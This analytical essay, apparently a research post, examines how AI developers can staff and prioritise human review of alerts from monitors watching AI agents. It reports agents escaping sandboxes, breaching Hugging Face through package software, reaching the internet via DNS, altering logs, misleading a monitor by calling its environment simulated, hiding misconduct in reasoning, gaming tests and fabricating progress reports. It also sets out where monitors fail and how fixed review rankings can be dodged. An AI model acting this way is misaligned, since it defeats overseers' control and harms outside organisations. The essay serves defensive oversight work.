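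A random sample is most likely to catch agents that misbehave repeatedly. Each missed case has a 5% chance of being selected, so an agent must have 14 missed cases before the sample is more likely than not to include at least one. Sampling also adds a lot of work when flags are rare. In the worked example, 5% of the unflagged actions would be 5 billion a day, 50 times the number of flags, and would include about 50 of the 1,000 harmful actions that the first monitor missed. Sampling adds proportionally much less work if the first stage flags a lot. With a first stage like auto mode's, which flags 8.5% of innocent actions, a 5% sample of the rest would increase the second stage's work by only about half.

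### The Hugging Face incident and its replay

OpenAI expanded the system after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The company was testing an internal research model on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, in an environment meant to have no internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the agents escaped through an unknown vulnerability in software that stores copies of code packages. They used the package software as a message board, according to Diario TI, and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They reached a database that held solutions to the test, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI hadn't switched on its misalignment monitors for these evaluations, so the incident didn't test how well they worked.

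OpenAI then replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors running. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff could have stopped them in time. That is plausible, but OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident it had already studied in detail. Replaying one real incident also doesn't measure false alarms, because a monitor that raised an alert every half hour, whatever the agents did, would have passed.

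A detection during a live training run in September is better evidence. A model used DNS queries, the lookups that translate web addresses into numerical ones, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, The Tribune reports. But one success doesn't establish the system's sensitivity, because nobody knows how many similar cases it missed.

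Diario TI notes that OpenAI published no numerical detection rates, and none of these press accounts gives the number of alerts or the share that were correct. False alarms still seem to be a problem after all the screening, since Diario TI reports that they prevent OpenAI from alerting staff around the clock about every kind of work. Only alerts about the most advanced training runs can wake someone at night. Alerts on other traffic go out during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off alerts for internal Codex use.

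An earlier OpenAI monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the work of internal coding agents. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Blockchain News, 2026) reports that in five months the monitor analysed tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or about seven a day, and none of the highest severity. Many came from staff testing the monitor with deliberate misconduct, so even a high share of correct alerts wouldn't show its precision on ordinary work. If a billion agents each produced one trajectory a day, an alert on one trajectory in 50,000 would still mean 20,000 alerts a day.

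METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, tested OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July and found gaps that could have left agents' actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### Salesforce's 30 alerts a day

The software company Salesforce has reported one of the largest reductions from traffic to alerts. Its Agentforce platform hosts agents that customers build. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a summary of a March 2026 talk by two members of the company's security team, reports about 1.8 million prompts a day from 55,000 customer organisations and more than 12,000 active agents. The monitoring system produces fewer than 30 alerts a day from these prompts.

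Salesforce can't read the prompts, because they are its customers' data. Its monitor instead uses records of what each agent did, such as how often it queried a database, how much data it retrieved and whether it accessed fields it had never used before. The monitor compares each session with the normal behaviour of the user, the agent and the organisation. A session that looks unusual in one of these comparisons may be noise, but the team expects sessions to look unusual in all three by chance much less often.

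That reasoning works only if the three measures have different causes of error. If a finance manager asks an agent for a year's records to prepare an annual report, the user, the agent and the organisation could all look unusual at once.

Salesforce raises one alert for every 60,000 prompts. The summary calls this a "signal-to-noise ratio", but it doesn't measure how many alerts are correct. It would be the same whether all 30 daily alerts were correct or Salesforce picked 30 prompts at random. At the time of the talk, staff were still scoring past alerts to find out how many were real abuse. They would also need to know how much abuse the monitor missed before they could judge whether 30 alerts a day was the right number.

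The low count is partly a choice, because the speakers recommended adjusting the detection rules until they produce the desired number of alerts. This keeps the workload manageable, but if abuse became ten times as common, a system that always produced 30 alerts would hide most of the increase. At a fixed rate of one alert per 60,000 actions, the worked example's 100 billion actions would produce about 1.7 million alerts a day.

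Salesforce's system also needs time to build a baseline for each new agent. The team expects extra false alarms during roughly the agent's first 14 days, and the pilot system takes 12 to 24 hours to detect anything. An agent created for one task might finish before the system has a baseline for it or produces a result.

A tool that scored the complexity of database queries failed to improve the monitor. The team had built it because they expected attackers to write unusually complex queries, but the agents write the queries themselves, so the score mostly reflected how customers had designed their agents. Simple counts of how often an agent ran and how often it touched sensitive data worked better and were much easier to build.

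### What the stages cost to run

Staging lets a company use an expensive reviewer without running it on everything. If stage *i* costs *c*ᵢ per case and passes on a share *p*ᵢ of what it reads, the average cost per action in a three-stage chain is

*c*₁ + *p*₁*c*₂ + *p*₁*p*₂*c*₃.

Suppose, using invented prices, that the first check in the worked example costs a hundredth of a cent per action, the second a cent and the third a dollar. Running the first check on 100 billion actions would cost $10 million a day. The second would cost about $1 million for 100 million flags, and the third another $1 million for the million that remain. The total of $12 million a day is a little over a cent per agent. Running the third check on every action would cost $100 billion a day.

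Most of the money therefore goes on the cheapest check, so cutting its cost can save a company far more than cutting the cost of the others. Activation probes suit this role because they reuse numbers that the model computes anyway. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when agents cheat to earn a reward in training, and presents them as efficient enough for real-time use at scale. Goodfire sells tools for inspecting models' internals, so it has an interest in that conclusion. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) also finds that probes offer good protection for their cost in systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But those systems are designed to detect users who misuse a model, and according to the review, neither deals with a model that learns during training to evade the probes.

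Auto mode saves computation in a similar way. Its first stage produces one token and has a false-positive rate of 8.5%, so only about one innocent action in 12 goes on to the second stage. The second stage's input is identical except for the last instruction, which lets Claude Code reuse nearly all the processing from the first. This saves computation, but it means the second stage gets no evidence that the first one lacked.

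Shared errors add little to the computing bill but much more to the cost of human review. If 1% of false flags got past every stage, the third check would run on 2 million cases instead of 1 million and cost another $1 million a day. At $10 per review, investigating every alert would cost about $10 million a day, compared with $173,000 if the errors were independent.

### How reliable AI reviewers are

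The later stages are mostly language models, and their reliability varies widely. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether AI guardrails take account of what a user has authorised. In one set of 24 linked pairs of cases, the small model Qwen3.5-9B judged both cases correctly in only four pairs, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B did so in 23. A small model used in a later stage may therefore make the mistakes it is supposed to correct.

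Another guardrail in the study, PolicyGuard, gave no valid verdict on 67 of 160 test cases. A company has to decide in advance what happens to such cases. It could miss real misconduct by discarding them, but if it passes them on, at least 42% of everything the reviewer reads would go to the next stage at that rate.

Diario TI reports that in OpenAI's tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, monitors based on the larger GPT-5.6 Sol also caught significantly more cases than those based on Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledged that part of the gap arose because it had optimised the monitors' instructions for Sol. Anthropic's monitors for internal use are weaker models than the ones they watch, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). When David Rein of METR tested part of Anthropic's monitoring in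 March 2026, very basic attempts at manipulation fooled the monitors.

Using a different company's model for one stage might make it less common for the stages to make the same errors. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) showed that this is technically possible by running auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. But if the log is incomplete, a different model reading it would still lack the same facts.

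It is especially risky for several stages to rely on an agent's written reasoning. Mythos 5 misled a monitor by writing that its surroundings were simulated, and if such a claim misleads even one stage, the case never reaches a person. OpenAI has found that a model penalised in training for revealing misconduct in its reasoning can learn to hide it, so the company does not change a model's rewards when a training sample triggers the monitors. It also thinks that advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals.

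Wrong dismissals are hard to find afterwards. In the worked example with independent errors, the second and third stages dismiss about 100 million flags a day, and 1,710 of these, about one in 58,000, are real cases. A person who rechecked 1,000 randomly chosen dismissals every day would find a real case about once every two months.

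## How many alerts reviewers can investigate

Screening reduces the number of alerts, but people still have to investigate the ones that remain. If *A* alerts arrive in a day and the reviewers have time for *C* of them, then

investigated fraction = min(1, *C*/*A*),

which means *C*/*A* or 1, whichever is smaller. Ten reviewers who can each handle 50 alerts a day would investigate all of 400 alerts but only half of 1,000.

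### Staffing the worked example

Suppose the worked example has 10,000 reviewers, each handling 50 cases a day. That allows a little under ten minutes per case in an eight-hour day. Without automated screening, all 100 million flags become alerts and the reviewers can investigate 500,000 of them, or 0.5%. If they choose at random, they reach about 45 of the day's 10,000 harmful actions. The table compares this with the three-stage screening described earlier, when the stages' errors are independent and when 1% of the false flags deceive every stage:

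| | Alerts a day | Reviewers needed to investigate all | Fraction that 10,000 reviewers investigate | Harmful actions they reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 100 million | 2 million | 0.5% | 45 |
| Screening, shared errors | 1.02 million | 20,000 | 49% | 3,600 |
| Screening, independent errors | 17,000 | 350 | 100% | 7,290 |

Even with shared errors, screening lets the same staff reach about 80 times as many harmful actions. It also limits what they can find, because the 2,710 cases that the monitors missed or discarded never reach reviewers. Investigating every unscreened flag would find 9,000 harmful actions. But a company checking unscreened flags at random would need about 1.6 million reviewers to find more than the 7,290 that 350 reviewers can find after good screening.

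When there are more alerts than the reviewers can handle, and they choose at random, the number of harmful actions they reach is simply

*C* × precision.

Doubling the precision therefore helps as much as doubling the staff. The number of agents doesn't appear in this expression, so if it doubled and the staff stayed the same, the reviewers would still reach 45 harmful actions a day, but out of 20,000 instead of 10,000. Unlike precision, the fraction of harmful actions investigated falls as the number of agents grows, unless the company hires more reviewers.

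Two million reviewers for a billion agents is one reviewer for every 500 agents. Investigating every flag at the hypothetical price of $10 per review would cost about $1 per agent per day, which some companies might pay for agents that do valuable work. But the job would be very monotonous. If only one flag in 11,000 were real, a reviewer who handled 50 flags every working day would see a real case about once a year, and might not recognise it.

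The figure of 50 cases a day suits alerts that a reviewer can dismiss quickly. A real case takes longer because someone has to work out what the agent did, stop it and tell the people affected. If a false alert took ten minutes and a real case took four hours, the 17,000 alerts left after good screening would need about 3,900 reviewers instead of 350. Higher precision therefore means fewer alerts but more work per alert. A company also has to cover days off, so keeping 350 reviewers on duty every day takes about 580 employees if each works 220 days a year.

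A company can also reach an investigated fraction of 100% by letting fewer flags become alerts. Anthropic's offline monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 cases go to human reviewers. If reviewers investigate all 50, the investigated fraction is 100%, although they have looked at only about one flag in 2,000. The fraction therefore means little unless the company also publishes the share of flags that become alerts.

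### Why alerts wait

Having slightly more capacity than alerts is enough to investigate everything eventually, but the alerts may wait a long time. Suppose one reviewer can clear an average of 50 alerts a day. In the simplest model of a queue, alerts arrive independently at random times and the time each one takes also varies randomly. The average time from an alert's arrival until the reviewer has finished with it is then

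1/(*C* − *A*) working days.

With 45 alerts a day, this is 0.2 of a working day, or about an hour and a half. With 49, it is a full day. With 51, the backlog grows by an average of one alert a day until the company adds capacity or drops some alerts.

At 49 alerts a day, the reviewer is still idle 2% of the time. But this idle time comes when the queue is empty, and the reviewer can't use it on alerts that haven't arrived yet. After several long cases in a row, the reviewer has almost no spare time to catch up.

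A large team can work much closer to its limit. The 350 reviewers in the worked example could clear 17,500 alerts a day and would receive about 17,290, so they would be busy nearly 99% of the time. If they all took alerts from a single queue, the standard formula gives an average wait of under two minutes before someone opened an alert, because one of the 350 is usually about to finish a case. If each reviewer had a separate queue, an alert would take an average of 1.7 working days to clear.

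This advantage depends on any reviewer being able to take any alert. A company that needs one specialist to judge loan decisions and another to judge database changes has two small queues instead of one large one. A thousand small companies with one reviewer each have a thousand small queues. A billion agents spread over many companies would therefore need more reviewers than if all their alerts went into one queue, or their alerts would wait longer.

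### Bursts

The queue formula assumes that alerts arrive independently, but flags from copies of the same model often share a cause and arrive together. If *B* extra alerts arrive at once, clearing them takes about

*B*/(*C* − *A*) days,

because reviewers can use only their spare capacity on the backlog. A single reviewer who normally receives 45 alerts a day would need 20 working days to clear 100 extra ones, although they amount to only two days' work.

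A burst is much worse for a large team with almost no spare capacity. The worst model update that Shire and Kim tested raised a classifier's false-positive rate fifteenfold. Suppose an update did the same for one day to the false alerts that remain after good screening in the worked example. About 157,000 alerts would arrive, and the 350 reviewers would end the day with about 140,000 left over. With spare capacity of 210 alerts a day, they would need nearly two years to clear the backlog. If they took alerts in order of arrival, an alert that came in the next morning would wait eight working days. With 10% more reviewers, the backlog would last about 70 days.

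Reviewers could clear such a backlog much faster if they recognised the common cause and settled the alerts as a group, but they might dismiss a real case along with the false alarms. A company might also borrow staff or temporarily turn off the agents that cause the alerts. But a company that staffs only for the average day would depend on these emergency measures after every bad update.

### Alerts that lose their value

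Some alerts are worth much more if a reviewer sees them at once. An agent that is copying customer records, for example, may finish within the hour. Suppose the harm that a review could still prevent halves every 30 minutes. For one reviewer with a capacity of 50 alerts a day, the queue model gives these results:

| Alerts a day | Average time until finished | Alerts still waiting after 15 minutes | Harm still preventable when the review ends |
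|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14 minutes | 10% | 76% |
| 25 | 19 minutes | 23% | 69% |
| 40 | 48 minutes | 59% | 47% |
| 45 | 1 hour 36 minutes | 77% | 31% |
| 49 | 8 hours | 95% | 8% |

The reviewer investigates every alert in every row. To start nine out of ten investigations within 15 minutes, the reviewer can take only about 15 alerts a day and must be idle 70% of the time. A manager who judges reviewers by how many cases they close would probably see the idle time as waste.

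These figures also assume that someone is always on duty. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 full-time employees, because a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40. If reviewers work only office hours, as OpenAI's do for all but its most advanced training runs, an alert raised at 6 p.m. on a Friday waits 63 hours for review.

Reviewing an alert quickly doesn't help unless someone can also stop the agent. In OpenAI's DNS incident of September 2026, a person acknowledged the alert within three minutes. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that the automatic "kill switch" then failed, and the training run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it manually. For preventing harm, the relevant response time is the time until the agent stops, which here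 was more than 50 times as long as the time to acknowledge the alert.

Reviewers can also investigate an alert and make the wrong decision. On 27 June 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a cybersecurity tool alerted the company to suspicious activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but the on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. A month earlier, another team had seen an agent use the same board. More reviewers wouldn't necessarily have helped, since people had already noticed the problem twice.

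### What investigations have cost AI developers

Searching for agents' past misconduct can be expensive. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* describes one such search, using figures from OpenAI's update of 30 September 2026. The company is searching about 50 petabytes of logs from training and testing, which it estimates would take one person 66 million years to read. The search uses about 7,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, "at a cost of over half a million dollars a day". After a broad search, AI reviewers narrow down the results in three passes, and human investigators look at each remaining case.

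The cost is about $70 per chip per day, so it probably covers computing but not the investigators' pay. A month at this rate costs at least $15 million. The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI expects the review to take months. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI plans to devote more computing power to it.

By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. If the review had cost $15 million by then, it had cost less than $150,000 per organisation notified. This estimate is rough, because the daily cost may have changed and one organisation may account for many cases. Some of the incidents may also have been minor, because OpenAI notifies an organisation when a model bypassed the organisation's security controls or affected the availability of its services, and prefers to notify in doubtful cases. Zahn reports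 that after one month the company hadn't found another compromise as serious as the Hugging Face breach.

The review has also been slow. OpenAI's agents accessed four Australian government websites without authorisation in June. The review found this in mid-August, and the company notified the agencies between 10 and 24 September. Automated searching can evidently speed up finding cases, but the steps that follow still take weeks. Someone has to establish what the agent accessed, decide whether the incident meets the criteria for notification and contact the right organisation.

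A company may also have to search its records again when it changes what it counts as an incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the breach mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, and that such behaviour can cause harm in other ways too. For example, Zahn lists "agent spam" among the kinds of activity the review has found. This involves agents posting on other organisations' websites, which a search for break-ins alone could easily miss.

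Investigating one serious incident thoroughly can be expensive, even for outsiders. METR (2026) estimates that its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for the use of AI models. OpenAI provided the credits free. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and left out earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and how OpenAI had investigated the attack. At the invented price of $10 per review, $400,000 would pay for 40,000 ordinary reviews.

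Developers could have many cases to review. Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 26 September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. In each, a model had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a sandbox or trying to bypass a monitor. Some incidents came from tests in which the companies tried to provoke misconduct. Some attempts failed, and most of the incidents aren't known to have caused harm outside the companies.

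Mills points out that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misconduct can produce a total like this. For example, 4% of 500,000 runs would be 20,000 incidents. Such rates are plausible in adversarial tests. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in a set of tests where escaping was the only way to solve the task. We therefore can't infer much from the total about how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

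The incidents also differ from the flags in the worked example because someone or something has already judged the behaviour problematic. Reviewers mostly need to find out how serious each incident was, which may take much longer than dismissing a false alarm. If there were 30,000 incidents and each took ten minutes, 12 reviewers could finish in 50 working days. If each took a full day, 136 reviewers would need about a year.

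### Financial crime and child abuse reports

For years, banks and online platforms have produced more reports than the authorities can fully investigate. EU law requires banks and some other businesses to report transactions they suspect involve criminal money. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities investigated only about 10% of these reports further, a share that hadn't changed since 2006.

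Europol's 10% isn't quite the same as the investigated fraction defined here, because analysts may have read some of the other 90% of reports and sensibly decided that they needed no further work. The figure also depends on what countries count as a report. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands together received more than 65% of the reports, and Dutch businesses report transactions that are merely "unusual", from which the authorities pick out the suspicious ones. A country that collects reports this broadly will tend to investigate a smaller share of them, even if it investigates just as many cases.

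The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of child sexual abuse material and other exploitation. US law requires online platforms to report such material when they learn of it. Reports fell by 43%, from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because of a change that let platforms combine many reports about the same viral material into one. The centre counted 29.2 million separate incidents in 2024, about 19% below the number of reports in 2023.

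Researchers at Stanford University studied the system in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn, Thiel and colleagues, 2024). They heard estimates that roughly 5% to 8% of reports in the United States led to an arrest. The share investigated must be higher, since many investigations end without an arrest. The study found that officers had too many reports and often couldn't tell which to pursue. A report that would lead to a person who was abusing a child could look the same as one that would lead nowhere. Platforms often left out details that would have helped. If a platform didn't state that an employee had viewed a file, the police might need a warrant to open it.

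Reviewers of AI agents have some advantages over these investigators. A report from a bank or a platform usually covers only part of what a suspect did, and the police have to request the rest from other companies, which sometimes no longer have it. An AI developer can keep an agent's complete trajectory and run a better monitor over it months later, as OpenAI did when it replayed the Hugging Face incident. It can also stop an agent without identifying a suspect or proving a crime, and AI systems can do much of the investigating. The shares of 10% and 5% to 8% are therefore poor predictions of what share of alerts about AI agents people will be able to investigate.

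The advantage depends on the logs being complete and accurate, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face breach tried to alter theirs. An agent's actions may also leave evidence on systems that its developer doesn't control. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents also got into an environment belonging to a customer of Modal Labs and an account at another, unnamed service. Srikumar and Nguyen note that when agents are in ordinary use, several organisations may each hold part of the record and not share it. A reviewer at one of them may then have much the same difficulty as a police officer with an incomplete report.

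Companies that monitor their own agents also have different incentives from banks. A bank risks a penalty if it fails to report a suspicious transaction, while the authorities pay for most of the investigation, so it has a reason to report too much. An AI developer that investigates its own alerts pays to investigate every false one, so it has a reason to set the alert threshold too high.

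## Choosing which alerts to investigate

When a company has more alerts than its reviewers can handle, the misconduct they find depends on which alerts they choose. In the worked example, 10,000 reviewers who pick 500,000 alerts at random reach only about 45 of the day's 10,000 harmful actions. They could reach far more by choosing better.

### How capacity sets the threshold

Suppose reviewers start with the highest-scoring flag and work down until the day ends. The score they reach is then the real threshold. The monitor may flag everything above 70, but if the reviewers get only as far as 93, a flag that scores 85 has no effect. With *N* actions and time for *C* reviews, the real threshold *t* is the score at which

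*N*(*πs*(*t*) + (1 − *π*)*f*(*t*)) = *C*,

where *s*(*t*) and *f*(*t*) are the monitor's sensitivity and false-positive rate at that score.

The reviewers in the worked example can look at 500,000 of 100 billion actions, or 5 in a million, so the false-positive rate at the real threshold is also about 5 in a million. The share of harmful actions above that threshold depends on the monitor. Suppose the scores of innocent and harmful actions follow two bell curves of equal width. A sensitivity of 90% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% then determines the distance between the curves, and 48% of harmful actions score above the real threshold. The reviewers would see about 4,800 harmful actions, over 100 times as many as if they chose alerts at random.

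Real monitors probably don't rank the most suspicious actions this well. For instance, if 10 million innocent actions share the top score, reviewers have to choose at random among all the actions with that score.

The real threshold also moves from day to day. If the number of agents doubled and the staff stayed the same, the reviewers could look at only 2.5 actions in a million and would reach 42% of harmful actions instead of 48%. A burst of high-scoring false alarms has a similar effect, because it pushes real cases down the list.

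### Ranking by expected harm

Ranking by suspicion ignores how much damage each case could do. A company can instead rank alerts by expected harm, which is the probability that an alert is real multiplied by the harm that a review would prevent if it is. Here are five invented alerts:

| What the agent did | Probability that the alert is real | Harm prevented if real | Expected harm prevented | Rank by suspicion | Rank by expected harm |
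|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrote a test so that its code would pass | 60% | $200 | $120 | 1 | 5 |
| Opened a file of passwords | 30% | $5,000 | $1,500 | 2 | 3 |
| Began emailing clients without approval | 20% | $2,000 | $400 | 3 | 4 |
| Began copying customer records to an unfamiliar server | 10% | $100,000 | $10,000 | 4 | 2 |
| Tried to delete a database's only backup | 2% | $1 million | $20,000 | 5 | 1 |

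A reviewer with time for two alerts would prevent an average of $1,620 of harm by following the first ranking and $30,000 by following the second. But under the second ranking, both alerts would be false 88% of the time. A manager who judged reviewers by the share of their alerts that were real would therefore push them towards the first ranking, even though it prevents less harm.

If reviews take different amounts of time, the company should rank alerts by the expected harm prevented per hour of review. Suppose the backup alert takes eight hours to investigate and the customer-records alert takes one. Investigating the backup alert prevents an expected $2,500 of harm per hour, compared with $10,000 for the customer-records alert, so the reviewer should start with that one.

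Social media companies already rank posts in a similar way. Meta ranks posts for human review by how severe the harm could be, how quickly people are sharing them and how likely they are to break its rules. For AI agents, the equivalent of a quickly shared post might be an error that many copies of a model are repeating.

Expected harm is only as accurate as the estimates of probability and severity used to calculate it. If the backup alert's probability were 0.1% instead of 2%, the alert would drop from first place to third, and a company would have to review a few hundred similar alerts to tell which probability was right. Severity is hard to estimate too. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has language models rate the severity of misconduct in ChatGPT conversations from 0 to 7. GPT-5's ratings were closer to those of human experts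 than the ratings from the older models o3 and o1. But a 6 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 3, so a company would have to convert such ratings into amounts of harm before multiplying them by probabilities.

Alerts about very large harms can also crowd out the rest of the ranking. An alert with a one-in-a-million chance of a $100 billion disaster has an expected harm of $100,000, more than any of the five above. With enough such alerts, reviewers would never look at anything else. Reserving some reviews for each kind of harm would avoid this and make the choice of alerts less sensitive to errors in the most extreme estimates.

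### Why some reviews should be random

Both rankings send reviewers to actions that the monitor has already flagged. To learn what the monitor misses, reviewers also have to look at actions it didn't flag. Facebook (2019) gives a similar reason for measuring how often people see harmful posts, including those that nobody detected or reported. Google's *Transparency Report* describes how YouTube takes a sample of all video views and sends the videos to reviewers, who decide which ones broke the rules.

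The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects about 15,000 tax returns a year at random and examines them almost line by line, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). It uses only these random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train the model that picks returns for targeted audits. A model trained only on targeted audits would learn mostly about the kinds of evasion that the IRS already suspected.

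Random samples work much less well when misconduct is as rare as in the worked example. At a base rate of 1 in 10 million, a random sample of 1 million actions contains an average of 0.1 harmful actions, and the probability that it contains none is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 90%.

If a sample of a million actions contains no harmful ones, the rule of three shows only that the base rate is probably below 3 in a million. There could still be up to 300,000 harmful actions a day, 30 times the true number. Meta has the same problem with its rarest violations, for which it reports only an upper limit.

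Reviewers would have to sample 30 million actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful action. To have the same chance of finding one that the monitor missed, they would have to sample 300 million unflagged actions, because only about one in 100 million of those is harmful. That would take the 10,000 reviewers 600 days if they did nothing else.

An AI reviewer could read the sample first. At one cent per action, reviewing 300 million actions would cost $3 million. But if it had the same false-positive rate as the monitor in the worked example, it would raise 300,000 false flags along with about three true ones. It might also miss the same cases as the monitor.

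Random samples are much better at finding common misconduct that nobody thought to look for. If agents misled their users in one of every 10,000 actions and the monitor had no rule for it, a random sample of 100,000 actions would contain about ten examples. OpenAI passes a random 5% of unflagged traffic to its next monitor, which could reveal such a gap if that monitor detects the behaviour.

### Stratified and weighted samples

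Stratified sampling divides the actions into groups, called strata, and draws a chosen number from each. Suppose the 1% of unflagged actions with the highest scores, about 1 billion, contain 900 of the 1,000 harmful actions that the monitor missed. A company that can review 1 million actions could take 900,000 from this group and 100,000 from the other 98.9 billion. It would then find an average of 0.8 missed cases, instead of the 0.01 expected from a uniform random sample, and would have about a 55% chance of finding at least one.

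To estimate the total, the company has to correct for having sampled some actions more heavily than others. If it selects action *i* with probability *pᵢ*, each harmful action it finds counts as 1/*pᵢ* cases:

estimated number of harmful actions = Σ 1/*pᵢ*, summed over the harmful actions in the sample.

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is correct on average if every action has some chance of being selected. In the example, a harmful action found in the high-scoring group counts as about 1,100 cases, and one found in the low-scoring group counts as about 989,000. Finding just one in the low-scoring group would raise the estimate from roughly 1,000 missed cases to nearly a million, so the company should treat one day's estimate with great caution.

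Weighted sampling does the same without fixed groups by making *pᵢ* rise with the suspicion score. Henderson and colleagues combined the two methods on past IRS data, drawing returns at random but favouring riskier ones. Their method recovered about as much tax as the alternatives and kept the estimate of unpaid tax unbiased, but the estimate varied more. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment also recovered a lot of tax but gave badly biased estimates. Adding even a few random audits greatly reduced the bias.

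Other researchers have developed similar methods for very rare events. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) presents a method that adjusts the sampling probabilities as reviewers' verdicts arrive, for problems with only one positive case in a million. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses one model to help choose posts and a language model to label them.

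An AI developer can also estimate how often its model will misbehave by testing less safe versions of it. Pernice and Aranguri measured harmful behaviour in blends of a model and a less safety-trained version of it, where the behaviour was common, and extrapolated the trend to the safer model. This took a thirtieth as many runs as ordinary sampling. The estimate is rough, and it does not identify which deployed agents have misbehaved.

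### How much a weak signal helps

A company can also sample more heavily from conversations where users seem unhappy. Sheahan reports that ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

If the same factor applied in the worked example, the base rate among such cases would rise from 1 in 10 million to at most 1 in 5 million. At that upper limit, a sample of 1 million would contain no harmful actions 82% of the time, compared with 90% before. A company would need to sample 15 million to be 95% sure of including a harmful action. For comparison, a flag from the worked example's monitor raises the odds of harm 900-fold.

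Looking only at unhappy users would also miss most of the misconduct. If 5% of conversations got worse and those were twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they would contain only about 10% of all violations.

The signal is more useful for the failures Sheahan describes, many of which are probably far more common than 1 in 10 million. In one conversation, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and made up progress reports. In another, it wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows when the user may have wanted to clear only certain cells. The user's annoyance revealed the mistake, which would have been hard to spot from the code alone. Users' reactions can point to problems that nobody has written a rule for. But many agents work for hours without a user, and a user who asked for the misconduct may be happy with it.

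### Unpredictable selection

Another weakness of a fixed ranking is that if an agent or the person directing it knows how the ranking works, they can choose misconduct that ranks too low for anyone to investigate. Suppose an attacker gains 10 from one kind of attack and 5 from another, but nothing from an attack that is investigated, and the reviewer has time to investigate only one. If the reviewer always checks for the more valuable attack, the attacker uses the other and gains 5. If the reviewer instead chooses at random, checking for the more valuable attack two-thirds of the time, the attacker gains an average of only 3.3 from either attack, even if they know the probabilities.

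*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) extended this reasoning to include punishment. In one example, a hospital checks whether its employees have looked at patients' records without good reason. The hospital commits to a probability of checking each possible target and to a level of punishment. An employee who knows both then chooses the target that is best for them. Harsher punishment deters more but also harms the hospital, for example by making the workplace fearful, so the maximum punishment isn't always best. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) covers inspectors who can each check only some of the targets, much like reviewers who specialise in loans or databases.

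*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) tested unpredictable selection on security alerts. In the simulation, a network produced about 92,000 false alerts every half hour, and in one set of tests the defender could investigate 1,000 alerts per period. The attacker knew the defender's policy and could see which alerts were waiting. Following the detection software's priority ranking did worse than dividing the reviews equally among the types of alert. The researchers' policy, which combined random choice with what it had learned about attacks, did about 50% better than equal division. Because an attack often sets off several types of alert, the policy could check whichever type had few false alarms at the time.

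Much of that advantage depends on the attacker adapting. In a second test, on credit card fraud, the policy beat the alternatives by at least 25% in most cases. But when the simulated attacker attempted the most valuable frauds, an older method did 8% to 13% better. Similarly, a coding agent that exceeds its permissions by mistake isn't trying to avoid reviewers, so choosing alerts at random instead of by expected harm would only waste reviews.

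In the bell-curve illustration, if the company moved a tenth of its 500,000 reviews from the lowest-ranked alerts it reviews to flags chosen at random, it would review about 90 fewer harmful actions, a 2% drop from 4,800. But each flag ranked too low to be reviewed otherwise would have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of review, which might not discourage a determined attacker.

### Whether deterrence works on AI agents

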